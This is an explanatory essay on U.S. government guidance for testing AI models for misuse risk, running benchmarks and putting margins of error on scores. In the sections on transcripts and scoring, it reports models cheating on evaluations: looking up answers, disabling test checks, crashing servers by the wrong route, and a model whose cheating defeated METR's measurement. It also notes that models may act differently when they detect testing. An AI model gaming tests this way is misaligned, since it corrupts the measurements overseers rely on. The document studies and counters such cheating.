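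The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted AISI to recommend outright that developers not run close-match tests involving dangerous transmissible agents. It had already warned that developers might feel pressure to do hazardous experiments to confirm what their red teams had found. The request is reasonable because a biological test could leave behind a dangerous organism or a written method for making one, whereas a tester can isolate a practice network and erase it afterwards.

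### Trying hard enough

The Core gives no standard for how much effort to put into elicitation. Under Practice 4.1, a developer maximizes the model's performance by adjusting its instructions and software or training it further on the task. If attackers could put in more effort than the testers did, the developer accounts for that when interpreting the result.

AISI's cyber appendix advises testers to give the model the tools a human expert would use, then read the transcripts to find out why it failed. They can improve the harness on a separate set of practice tasks so that they do not tailor it to the final test. They should also consider how much an attacker would be willing to spend. For the extortion group, this could mean many cheap attempts, and for a government, much longer runs on a single target.

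None of this establishes when to stop. Users may find better methods after release, so AISI suggests estimating how much performance could still improve, with a larger allowance for a model that is very different from earlier ones. It acknowledges that better estimation methods are needed. Two teams could both cite AISI's advice even if one added 10 percentage points to a score and the other added 30.

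Testing safeguards is a separate exercise. Under Practice 4.2, red teams try to get around the safeguards with resources similar to those of the attackers in the threat profile. If a red team has less time or expertise than those attackers, the developer can compensate by making the team's task easier.

The Johns Hopkins center thought AISI should also recommend studies of how much each safeguard reduces risk. Researchers could give groups of participants versions of a model with different levels of protection and compare how well the groups do. AISI calls for evidence that safeguards work before a developer relies on them. But a red team that gets past a safeguard shows that it can fail without measuring how much harm it would usually prevent.

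### Judging marginal risk

A test result describes what a model can do, while marginal risk is what the model adds to the tools and information people already have. If criminals can get the same help from a free model or a standard hacking tool, withholding a new model will prevent little harm.

In a worked example in AISI's cyber appendix, a developer first estimates the baseline risk, which is the present cost of a type of attack. This may include ransom payments, lost business and spending on defense. The developer then estimates how much the model would increase that cost.

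Suppose a model automates a task that takes up 20 percent of an attacker's time. Each attack now takes 80 percent as long, so the attacker can carry out 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many in the same period. If every attack causes the same harm, the new risk is 1.25 times the baseline, and the marginal risk is the difference, 0.25 times the baseline. If the model saves a fraction *f* of the time, the marginal risk is *f* ÷ (1 − *f*) times the baseline. Saving half the time would double the number of attacks.

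If extortion of this kind cost companies $4 billion a year, and finding vulnerabilities took 20 percent of the criminals' time, the model would add $1 billion. That assumes perfect efficiency and that the average criminal uses the model. If only one in five criminals used it, and all were equally active, the increase would be 5 percent, or $200 million.

AISI warns that the real relationship is unlikely to be this simple. Criminals may attack the easiest targets first, so additional attacks would succeed less often, but cheaper attacks could attract more criminals. A test can show whether the model performs the task, but the 20 percent, the $4 billion and the number of users have to come from other sources.

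The baseline also affects the answer. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours without AI, 90 hours with a model that is already available and 80 hours with a new one. The new model allows 25 percent more attacks than would be possible without AI, and 12.5 percent more than the available model allows. AISI tells developers to count existing models as part of the baseline, so the relevant figure is 12.5 percent.

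This makes sense for a single release, since the developer cannot undo what others have already published. But over several releases, each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so every developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk while the total risk grew considerably. AISI advises developers to update their estimates as circumstances change, but no practice makes anyone responsible for the total.

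For rare and severe events, AISI suggests estimating marginal risk by multiplying the harm by the increase in its probability. This is harder in biology because there have been few attacks from which to estimate a baseline. The marginal risk also depends on the attacker. A state laboratory that can already make a known pathogen may gain little from a model, while a less skilled person could gain more. AISI therefore recommends trials with human participants.

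### What the developer records

A developer testing under Practice 4.1 records the tasks used for each threat profile, the results, and a representative sample of the data. It describes each method, including the prompts and settings, in enough detail for someone to reproduce it. It also writes an analysis of how the tasks relate to the model's abilities and the feared misuse, including the uncertainties and limitations.

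That analysis resembles the written record of concept and formula that CDT had requested. Alder would have had to explain why a score of 58 percent on an exam meant that its model could not take over a network. Even a poor explanation would have given an assessor something to challenge.

An outside assessor is less certain to see it. In the first draft, AISI described these records as information a developer could share with the public or selected parties, and in the second it added that they could also be for internal use. The first draft also advised sharing information with people independent of the developer and able to publicize shortcomings. AISI removed that advice and suggested sharing information "as appropriate" to advance the science of AI safety.

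The second draft also weakened the advice on red teams. The first draft advised developers to rely on outside experts who were "meaningfully independent" of them. In the second, independence is one of several factors to consider, along with expertise and diversity of perspectives.

A second team with the full records could probably repeat the tests. It would have more trouble reproducing the estimate of marginal risk, because two careful teams could choose different attackers, baselines and allowances for elicitation.

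### Other changes between the drafts

More than 70 experts commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The largest additions were the three appendices on measurement methods, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse. They take up 33 pages, compared with 21 for the main text, and contain most of the advice specific enough to follow. The cyber appendix covers direct tests more because developers can build realistic computer systems to attack, while the chemical and biological appendix relies more on substitutes, expert judgment and cooperation with the government.

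Before the second draft, AISI had told developers to assess marginal risk by comparing a model with the alternatives available to an attacker. In the second draft, AISI made marginal risk part of the scope and added the worked cyber example. This partly answered GovAI's request for advice on how to estimate risk.

AISI also gave more attention to open models, whose weights anyone can download. SIIA had complained that the first draft treated all dual-use models alike. The draft's third objective concerned "model theft", which makes little sense for a company that gives its model away. AISI changed this to unauthorized access and added "if necessary". It suggested offering a model through a controlled service before releasing the weights, and working with the platforms that host open models to learn about misuse.

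The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations. Developers still have very limited means of withdrawing an open model once it is widely available, so they have more reason to test what the model could do after someone has removed its safeguards.

SIIA had also asked for guidance for the whole supply chain, and AISI added a section covering eight groups, including cloud companies, which can protect model weights, and application developers, which can use the original developer's risk information. Most of the practices are still for the original developer. This makes sense for dangerous abilities because the original developer knows the most about the model.

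Two other groups considered how the guidance applies over a model's life. IAPS, in its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*, recommended reorganizing the objectives to follow a model from before training through incident analysis. AISI kept seven objectives and added a diagram that matches them to stages of development. The Institute for Security and Technology (2025) responded to the second draft with material from four of its reports, including one on reducing malicious use at each stage for models with different degrees of openness.

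The changes to decisions about release were less prominent. In the first draft, a developer set a risk threshold for each threat profile. In the second, the developer considers its own risk tolerance and matches safeguards to the model's expected abilities, which is closer to the capability thresholds that GovAI favored. When a developer cannot manage a risk, the first draft's options were to modify, delay or cancel the release. AISI removed canceling from the second draft's list.

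### A draft without a final version

AISI released the second draft on January 15, 2025, and accepted comments until March 15. Five days after the release, Donald Trump returned to office and repealed the executive order that had called for the guidance. AISI had also cited a 2020 law and a national security memorandum as grounds for its work.

NIST does not seem to have published a final version. Digital Policy Alert's *United States of America* entry on the guidance shows nothing after the comment period closed, and NIST's announcement still presents the January 2025 text as a draft for comment. It is unclear whether NIST formally withdrew the guidance, plans to replace it or stopped work on it. The subject kept official support, since it matches the priorities Lutnick gave the renamed center. But developers that use the guidance are relying on an unfinished draft, with a definition taken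 from a repealed order.

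## Running a benchmark so that its score can be trusted

A developer that has chosen a test for a feared misuse still has to run it properly. In January 2026 CAISI (formerly AISI) published draft advice on this in NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In an automated benchmark, software or another AI model grades the answers.

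NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) is mainly for technical staff at companies that develop or use AI and at outside testing organizations. It describes nine voluntary practices in three groups: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results. CAISI calls the practices preliminary and expects to write separate guidelines for other kinds of tests.

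Comments on the initial draft closed on March 31, 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared. In July, testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union were still using the initial draft, which they built on in *Best Practice*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guide for outside testers.

### Purpose and choice of benchmark

Under Practice 1.1, a tester writes down what the results are for and what ability the test should measure. The purpose affects which number matters. A company choosing an office assistant will mostly want to know how a model does on average. CAISI notes in the draft that testers assessing high-stakes risks may look at a model's best or worst behavior instead.

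Under Practice 1.2, the tester picks benchmarks that suit the purpose. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the tester should document what each benchmark measures, and whether it measures the ability directly or only by proxy. Alder would have to write that an exam about computer security was a proxy for attacks on networks. CAISI also advises that automated benchmarks work best when tasks are structured, stable and easy to verify. Taking over a practice network is such a task, since a program can check whether the model succeeded, but guiding a beginner through a laboratory procedure is not.

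A benchmark can suit its purpose and still contain mistakes. In 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro and found faulty tasks in both. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real bugs from open-source software. A model writes a fix for each bug, and automated tests check whether the fix works. SWE-bench Pro is a harder set of the same kind.

Suppose that 25 of a benchmark's 500 tasks have tests that reject correct fixes. A perfect programmer would score 95 percent. A model's score of 97 percent would be suspicious, because the model must have passed at least 10 of the faulty tests, perhaps by reproducing expected answers from its training data. Faulty tasks also distort scores more as models improve, and they account for a larger share of failures. If a model solves 90 percent of the sound tasks and none of the faulty ones, about a third of its failures come from the faulty tasks.

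Practice 2.4, on debugging, is the most likely to expose such faults, because a tester who reads the failed attempts will find correct fixes among them. The International Network advises testers to inspect tasks by hand before they adopt a benchmark.

A separate problem is contamination, which CAISI covers under Practice 1.2. If a model's training data included the questions or answers, its score partly reflects memory. One remedy is to keep the questions private, as NIST does in one of its testing programs. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends withholding a large part of any benchmark and comparing scores on the public and private parts. If a model scored 80 percent on the public questions and 60 percent on equally difficult private ones, the gap would suggest contamination.

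A coalition of 18 civil rights and civil society groups, including CDT, argued that the highest-stakes decisions come at this early stage. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes a trial in which the alliance applied the draft to language models that recommend homes to buyers, to find out whether the models steered people by race. The groups concluded that a tester could run an evaluation well and still miss discrimination, because looking for it is not part of Practice 1.1 or Practice 1.2.

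NFHA's automated scoring missed invented facts and errors in the prompts that people found when they read the raw data. NFHA also relied on another company's model to grade the answers, so the test would stop working if that company withdrew the model.

The coalition asked NIST to recommend testing whether systems used in areas such as housing and lending treat otherwise identical people differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic, and whether their overall results put some groups at a disadvantage. It also wanted advice on what to do when a test uncovers harm. Some of its other requests, such as mandatory monitoring after release, would not fit easily in a voluntary document about benchmarks. The coalition's main argument also applies to dangerous abilities, since Alder could have followed every later practice perfectly and still used the wrong test.

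### The harness and the budget

Practice 2.1 covers the protocol, the full set of procedures for running the test. CAISI gives four aims for it: comparability between models, external validity (how closely the test resembles real use), cost control, and performance optimization, which is CAISI's term for elicitation. For an agent, the tester also has to choose a harness, set limits on time and money, and decide when to stop an open-ended task.

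These aims can conflict. In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a model has to work out. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another. ARC Prize published both results on the same day.

Between requests, ARC Prize's Standard harness keeps only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations, so Astra could reuse work it had already done.

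The technology news site TNW compared this with the effect of reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it answers. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. A tester who recorded the reasoning effort but not the harness would have left out the setting that affected the score more.

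The adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. A tester with a limit of $20,000 could have finished only the adapter run, which had the higher score. Applying the same spending limit to two harnesses can therefore favor the more efficient one.

OpenAI had already described a similar effect in its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the higher scores to the same two features, retained reasoning and condensed conversations. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra make the claim more credible.

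Astra's score on the Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, while its score with the adapter better shows what Astra can do with good software around it. For a dangerous ability, the higher score is usually more relevant because an attacker can pick whichever harness works better.

News outlets later made the mistake of comparing Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra had scored 62.7 percent. Astra's score on that harness was therefore about eight times Sol's, but the published comparison made it seem almost thirteen times as high. TNW acknowledged that it had made this comparison itself.

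Under Practice 2.1, a tester would document the harness, and under Practice 3.3, on qualified claims, the tester would report the harness with the score. ARC Prize had disclosed the difference, so the practices would have helped only if the people repeating the score had followed them too.

To balance comparability and elicitation, the International Network sensibly recommends always grading different models' outputs in the same way. But it allows testers to give each model different instructions when they want to find out the best it can do, because they learn little about a model's ability from a prompt that suits it badly.

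Searching for better prompts has its own risk. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 50 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 50 percent with every prompt. If the results are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 63 percent on average, purely by luck. The network therefore advises testers to divide a benchmark into separate sets:

- two to five tasks for exploring how the model behaves;
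- 70 to 80 percent of the tasks for tuning prompts and settings;
- 20 to 30 percent for the final score, which testers do not look at until they have finished tuning.

This is difficult with a small benchmark. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, so the final set would contain only 8 to 12, and each would be worth at least 8 percentage points of the score. The network says its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of tasks for exploration and tuning usually matters more.

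### Running the test and checking the transcripts

The network recommends small trial runs to catch bugs before anyone pays for a full one. Testers should keep complete logs and record the model version, the settings and the company that hosts the model. Hosts can run the same model with different limits on text length or with less precise numerical values, which may make it perform worse. A tester can compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large difference.

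Practice 2.4 covers finding what went wrong in a run. Sometimes the software worked as intended but the model found a way around the task. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's past transcripts for such cases. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the tester set it up, in a way that invalidates the measurement. In some cases a model found the answer somewhere it wasn't supposed to look (solution contamination). In others it satisfied the automated scorer without doing the intended task (grader gaming).

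| Benchmark | What models did | Minimum share of attempts that succeeded by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Crashed a server without using the specified security flaw | 4.8% |

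Most of these rates are low, which makes spot checks unreliable. At a rate of 0.3 percent, a tester who reads 50 transcripts at random has about a 14 percent chance of seeing at least one case. To have a 95 percent chance, the tester would have to read about 1,000.

CAISI uses AI models to search the transcripts and people to check what the models flag. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes what made the search more accurate. CAISI gave the reviewing models the intended solution to each task and examples of what did and did not count as cheating. It also combined the judgments of several models, because any one might make occasional mistakes.

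A low average rate of cheating can hide differences between models. On Cybench, NIST found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had used an online solution in three cases and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, in one. It found no cases for the other models it tested, so cheating had improved only these two models' results.

The search also revealed a problem with CAISI's own procedure. CAISI had run SWE-bench Verified with internet access, while other testers had run it without. It learned this from the others' published transcripts, because the benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify whether to allow access. Its policy is now to run coding tests offline. In cyber tests, it lets models install software and visit approved websites, since real security researchers also need to look things up.

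CAISI's instructions had also been unclear. In CVE-Bench, a model has to attack a server through a particular known flaw. The old prompt did not say the model had to use that flaw, and it prohibited looking up any more information, even though CAISI considered it reasonable to inspect the software's source code. Under the new rules, the model may inspect the code but may not look up ways to exploit the flaw, and it fails if it crashes the server without using that flaw.

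Models may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests they are being tested. The International Network advises testers to report any transcript in which a model mentions being tested, but warns that a model may detect a test without mentioning it.

### Scoring an attempt that involved cheating

Testers who find cheating have to decide how to count it. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had an extreme case in June 2026 while estimating the 50 percent time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Sol attempted more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

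METR could count a cheating attempt as a failure, count it as a success or discard it, and the choice affects the score. Suppose another model makes 100 attempts at a set of tasks, succeeding honestly in 45, failing honestly in 25 and cheating in 30. The table compares its success rate under each rule with the results METR (2026) published for Sol.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the invented example | METR's estimate for Sol | 95% confidence interval |
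|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 45% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 64% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | 75% | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR's highest estimate for Sol is about 24 times its lowest, and METR did not consider any of the estimates robust. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

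METR normally counts cheating as failure. This keeps shortcuts from improving a score but may underestimate the model, which might have been able to complete some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success may overestimate the model, because it may have had no other way to finish.

The transcript checks in CAISI's guidance would have exposed the cheating, but two teams using them might still have reached different estimates. In its separate advice on cheating, NIST suggests that testers could find and discard cheating attempts when they are rare, and automatically score them as failures when they are common. It does not give a threshold for choosing between the two. For now, publishing all three results, as METR did, is probably the best solution, because readers can see how much the estimate depends on the rule for handling cheating.

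### Consistency over several runs

Even without cheating, an average score can give a poor idea of how a model behaves. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argued that CAISI had concentrated on what models can do and should pay more attention to reliability. The AI RMF already treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI.

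For example, two agents could both average 70 percent on a set of 100 tasks. The steady agent always solves the same 70 and fails the other 30. The erratic agent has a 70 percent chance of solving any task on any attempt. If both attempt every task five times, the steady agent solves 70 tasks all five times, while the erratic one solves only about 17 all five times, since 0.7⁵ is about 0.17. But the erratic agent solves almost every task at least once, because its chance of failing a given task all five times is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent.

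A single run would give both agents a score of about 70 percent. A company automating its refunds would prefer the steady agent and could keep it away from the 30 tasks it fails. A criminal who could keep trying might prefer the erratic one.

The Princeton researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. They used 12 metrics to measure whether an agent behaves consistently, copes with changed conditions and can predict its own failures, and how serious those failures are.

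Accuracy rose steadily across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents often handled real technical failures well, such as a service that stopped responding, but could fail when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Most agents could not predict which tasks they would get wrong.

Grading errors in τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, also affected some of these measurements. An agent that was confident in a correct answer looked overconfident if the answer key was wrong. When the researchers used only tasks they had verified, almost all the agents predicted their own success more accurately.

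The researchers describe their findings as preliminary and based on a limited set of benchmarks. Their comment also gives the direction of most results but not the size, and newer models may be more reliable. But the argument for repeated runs does not depend on those results, because a single run cannot distinguish a steady agent from an erratic one.

CAISI's draft treats the number of attempts per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but the Princeton University team wants repeated runs to be a basic requirement. Five runs of Astra in the Standard harness, at $26,000 each, would cost $130,000. A large developer could easily pay that, but a small outside tester might have to choose between repeating one benchmark and running several.

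### Reporting the result

Under Practice 3.1, testers analyze their results and state the uncertainty. NIST has proposed statistical models for this in a separate publication. Under Practice 3.2, testers share the details of the test and consider publishing the result for each task as well as the total. CAISI describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Under Practice 3.3, testers avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark measured, such as Alder's conclusion that its model could not carry out a professional's attack.

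Transcripts give outsiders the best chance of finding mistakes that the tester missed. For example, people discovered that agents could find solutions to SWE-bench tasks in the version history of the code they were working on. The benchmark's maintainers had published logs from earlier tests, so others could check how much this loophole had affected the leaderboard.

Testers often cannot be so open about tests of dangerous abilities. Questions about making weapons could help someone make them, and a record of how a tester got around a model's safeguards would help others do the same. ISED suggests that testers share sensitive details only with the developer, governments and other trusted bodies. The public would learn how the tester created and checked the questions and what relationship, if any, the tester has with the developer, and might see some harmless examples. That is useful, but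 not enough for an ordinary outsider to repeat the test.

The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that CAISI's draft also does not specify how often to repeat a test, what change to a model should prompt a new test, or how the practices should differ when someone uses the results to certify a system or price insurance. The Box Commons promotes the certification of AI agents, so it has an interest in the subject, but its point about repetition is a good one. A developer may update a model or its harness several times a year, and each update can make an old score misleading.

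### The international guide and the meaning of a score

The International Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and includes the United States. Its guide closely follows the first two parts of AI 800-2, from defining the objective to debugging, and adds more specific advice on elicitation. It has no counterpart to the third part, on analysis and reporting, although it tells testers to state their uncertainty.

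The network explicitly excludes the interpretation of results from its scope. It also excludes the design of new tests, attempts to get around safeguards, expert assessments and studies of how much a model helps a person. Tests of agents, which include METR's coding tasks and CVE-Bench, are also out of scope, but the network says many of its practices apply to them and refers readers to AI 800-2 and other sources for the rest.

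These limits make sense for the intended readers, outside testers running existing benchmarks, often with little money. Advice on dividing up tasks or checking an automated grader can apply to almost any model, while the meaning of a score depends on the decision someone has to make. But a developer that fears a particular misuse also needs to know what its score means, and has to look beyond the network's guide to find out.

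## Putting a margin of error on a score

In its draft on benchmarks, CAISI tells testers to state their uncertainty but leaves the calculation to other publications. CAISI and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory published a method in February 2026 in NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. In that report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue that some common calculations give the wrong uncertainty or rest on assumptions that testers have not recognized.

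### Two kinds of accuracy

Keller and colleagues separate two quantities that testers usually report as one. Benchmark accuracy is a model's success rate on the benchmark's questions. Generalized accuracy is the success rate the model would have on all questions of that kind, including ones nobody has written yet.

Benchmark accuracy is occasionally all that a tester needs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test with published questions, where the aim is to learn those questions. But a developer worried about attacks on company networks wants to know how its model would perform on the networks criminals might attack, rather than on the practice networks the developer built. It therefore needs generalized accuracy, which is harder to estimate.

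### A score of 70 percent on 198 questions

Suppose a model answers 70 percent of 198 questions correctly, and the developer plans to add safeguards to any model whose generalized accuracy is above 75 percent. The model appears to fall below the cut-off, but another 198 questions of the same kind might have been slightly easier or harder for it.

The standard error measures how much a score typically varies for this reason. If questions are marked right or wrong and treated as independent draws from a large pool, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of questions. Here it is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 198), or about 3.3 percentage points. Multiplying the unrounded figure by 1.96 gives a margin of 6.4 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 63.6 to 76.4 percent. If testers repeated the exercise many times with new questions, about 95 percent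 of the resulting intervals would contain the model's generalized accuracy.

The 75 percent cut-off is inside the interval, so the result does not show whether the model is above or below it. If the score stayed the same, the developer would need about 323 questions to exclude 75 percent. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

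### What repeated runs can and cannot do

The developer might prefer to run the same 198 questions again, since writing good new ones is expensive. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how much rerunning helps. It divides the uncertainty in a score into two parts. One part comes from the model, which may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. The other comes from the choice of questions, because some are harder for the model than others.

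If *W* is the average variance of a single attempt at a question, *B* is the variance between questions in the model's chance of success, and the tester runs each of *n* questions *K* times, the standard errors are:

- √(*W* ÷ *Kn*) for benchmark accuracy;
- √((*B* + *W* ÷ *K*) ÷ *n*) for generalized accuracy.

More runs reduce *W* ÷ *K* toward zero but don't change *B*. For instance, a model might have a 90 percent chance of correctly answering each of 154 of the questions and no chance on the other 44. Its average is then 70 percent, *W* is 0.07 and *B* is 0.14. If the wider pool has the same mix of questions and the score stays at 70 percent, the 95 percent margins are as follows.

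| Runs of each question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% ± 3.7 | 70% ± 6.4 |
| 5 | 70% ± 1.6 | 70% ± 5.5 |
| 10 | 70% ± 1.2 | 70% ± 5.3 |
| 100 | 70% ± 0.4 | 70% ± 5.2 |

After ten runs, the developer can be confident that the model scores below 75 percent on these 198 questions. Even 100 runs would not let the developer rule out 75 percent on questions of this kind in general. Ten runs require 1,980 answers. Asking 1,980 different questions once each would instead give a margin of about 2 points for generalized accuracy.

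How much repeated runs help depends on the model. If a model always solves the same tasks and always fails the rest, repeated runs add no information about its generalized accuracy. If it has the same chance of solving every task, repeated runs are as informative as new questions. Repeated runs still show how consistent a model is, as Princeton University researchers argued, but they do not make up for a test with few questions.

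### Comparing two models

Developers often want to know whether a new model is better than an existing one, since marginal risk depends on the difference. Miller recommends comparing the two models' scores on each question. Models tend to do badly on the same questions, so much of the uncertainty from the choice of questions cancels out.

In one of his examples, two models answer the same 198 questions, and the tester wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between them. The difference would have to be at least 13.2 points with one run per question, or 7.5 points with ten. Wang found a larger gain on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. A tester comparing separate scores from single runs would need a gap of about 11 points for statistical significance. Matching the questions and averaging over many runs reduced this to between 2 and 4 points.

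Outsiders can't make this comparison if a developer publishes only the totals, because they need the result for each question to match the questions and separate *W* from *B*. That is a practical reason to follow CAISI's suggestion that testers consider publishing a result for each task.

### The mixed model

Keller and colleagues recommend a method that other fields have used for a long time, the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). It treats a correct answer as the joint result of how capable the model is and how hard the question is. In a basic form, it is:

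log(*p*ᵢⱼ ÷ (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)) = θᵢ + *b*ⱼ, with *b*ⱼ ~ Normal(0, τ²)

- *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly on one attempt.
- The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. It is 0 when the chance is 50 percent and about 2.2 when it is 90 percent.
- θᵢ (theta) is the model effect, which is higher for more capable models.
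- *b*ⱼ is the question effect, which is positive for easy questions and negative for hard ones.
- τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the question effects, or how much the questions differ in difficulty. The last part of the formula means that the question effects follow a bell curve centered on 0.

A model with θ = 1 has a 73 percent chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty. The chance rises to 88 percent on an easier question with *b* = 1, where the log-odds are 2, and falls to 27 percent on a harder one with *b* = −2, where the log-odds are −1. To find the model's generalized accuracy, the tester averages these chances over the whole bell curve. If τ is 1.5, the result is about 67 percent.

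A tester can fit the formula to several AI models at once, using all their answers to estimate how much the questions vary. This can give a narrower interval than using one model's answers alone, but the extra precision depends on four assumptions.

The formula treats the questions as a random sample from the pool the tester cares about, with difficulties that follow a bell curve. If half of them test simple recall and the other half long calculations, the difficulties may form two clumps, and the interval could be wrong. Benchmarks are also rarely random samples, because their developers choose questions that are interesting, easy to mark or hard for existing models.

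The formula also assumes that each question has the same effect for every AI model. A model that is unusually good at chemistry but poor at physics does not fit this assumption, and its single θ would hide the difference. The basic form further assumes that all questions separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the team that runs the mathematics testing platform MathArena, compares several variations of its statistical model, including one with this restriction. Nine of the top ten AI models stayed in the top ten in every variation, but the largest move among them was five places.

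The basic formula doesn't account for guessing on multiple-choice tests. Under it, a very weak model's chance of success falls toward zero, but guessing on a question with four options should succeed about 25 percent of the time. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a version with an extra term for guessing. Without this term, the fitted difficulties of the hardest questions can be misleading.

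Finally, the formula assumes that answers are independent once the model and question effects are known. Answers to questions that share a source, such as several about the same passage, can violate this assumption.

Another concern is that methods designed for human exams may not suit AI benchmarks. The mixed model is closely related to item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who answered different questions. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmarks usually have far more questions and fewer test-takers than human exams. The test-takers' abilities may also cluster, as one would expect when a few companies each release several similar models.

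### NIST's study of 22 models

Keller and colleagues tried the method on simulated results and on real ones from 22 frontier language models. They used three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics; BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks; and Global-MMLU Lite, which tests knowledge in several languages.

The study compared the GLMM with two simpler methods. One calculates the ordinary standard error from the spread of all the results, as in the example of 70 percent on 198 questions. The other, which NIST calls regression-free, also averages the scores but accounts for repeated runs and for which kind of accuracy the tester wants to measure. NIST's summary of the study, *New Report*, compares the intervals on GPQA-Diamond.

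| Method | Interval for benchmark accuracy | Interval for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | Much too wide | Valid, but the widest |
| Regression-free | Valid and narrower | Narrower with more runs per question |
| GLMM | Not shown | The narrowest, with more assumptions |

The three methods gave similar scores for each model, so the choice of method mainly affected how confident a tester could be. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A reader who sees one model ahead on a leaderboard could then be wrong to conclude that it was better at science, even though it did better on these questions.

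The estimates of question difficulty were perhaps more useful than the narrower intervals. Chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models. However, the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. Questions labeled as hard for undergraduates, hard for graduate students and suitable for experts all had about the same median difficulty. NIST suggests that different things may be hard for people and for models, or that the writers may have misjudged the difficulty even for people.

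Either explanation casts doubt on AISI's advice that failure on an easier task suggests the harder misuse is out of reach. If experts are poor judges of which tasks are easier for a model, that inference needs evidence from models. The study used GPQA-Diamond, which consists of exam questions, so it does not show that experts misjudge difficulty in hacking or laboratory work too, but developers should check.

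The GLMM also separates inconsistency on a single question from differences between questions. On BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged roughly 83 percent on both "Penguins in a Table" (word problems about small tables) and "Formal Fallacies" (judging whether arguments are valid). The models were more consistent on each penguin question than on each fallacy question, but their scores varied more from one penguin question to the next. A tester with money for more work should therefore lean toward writing new questions for the penguin task and rerunning existing ones for the fallacy task.

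### The method in government testing

CAISI already uses a similar statistical model. CAISI (2026) combined results from 16 benchmarks and 35 AI models to assess DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. In its formula, the log-odds of success equal the AI model's capability minus the question's difficulty, which is the basic GLMM with the sign of the question effect reversed. CAISI then converted the capabilities to a scale on which a 400-point increase means ten times the odds of solving a task.

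DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 ± 28, where the margins give 95 percent intervals. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's. GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 ± 46, so its interval overlaps DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

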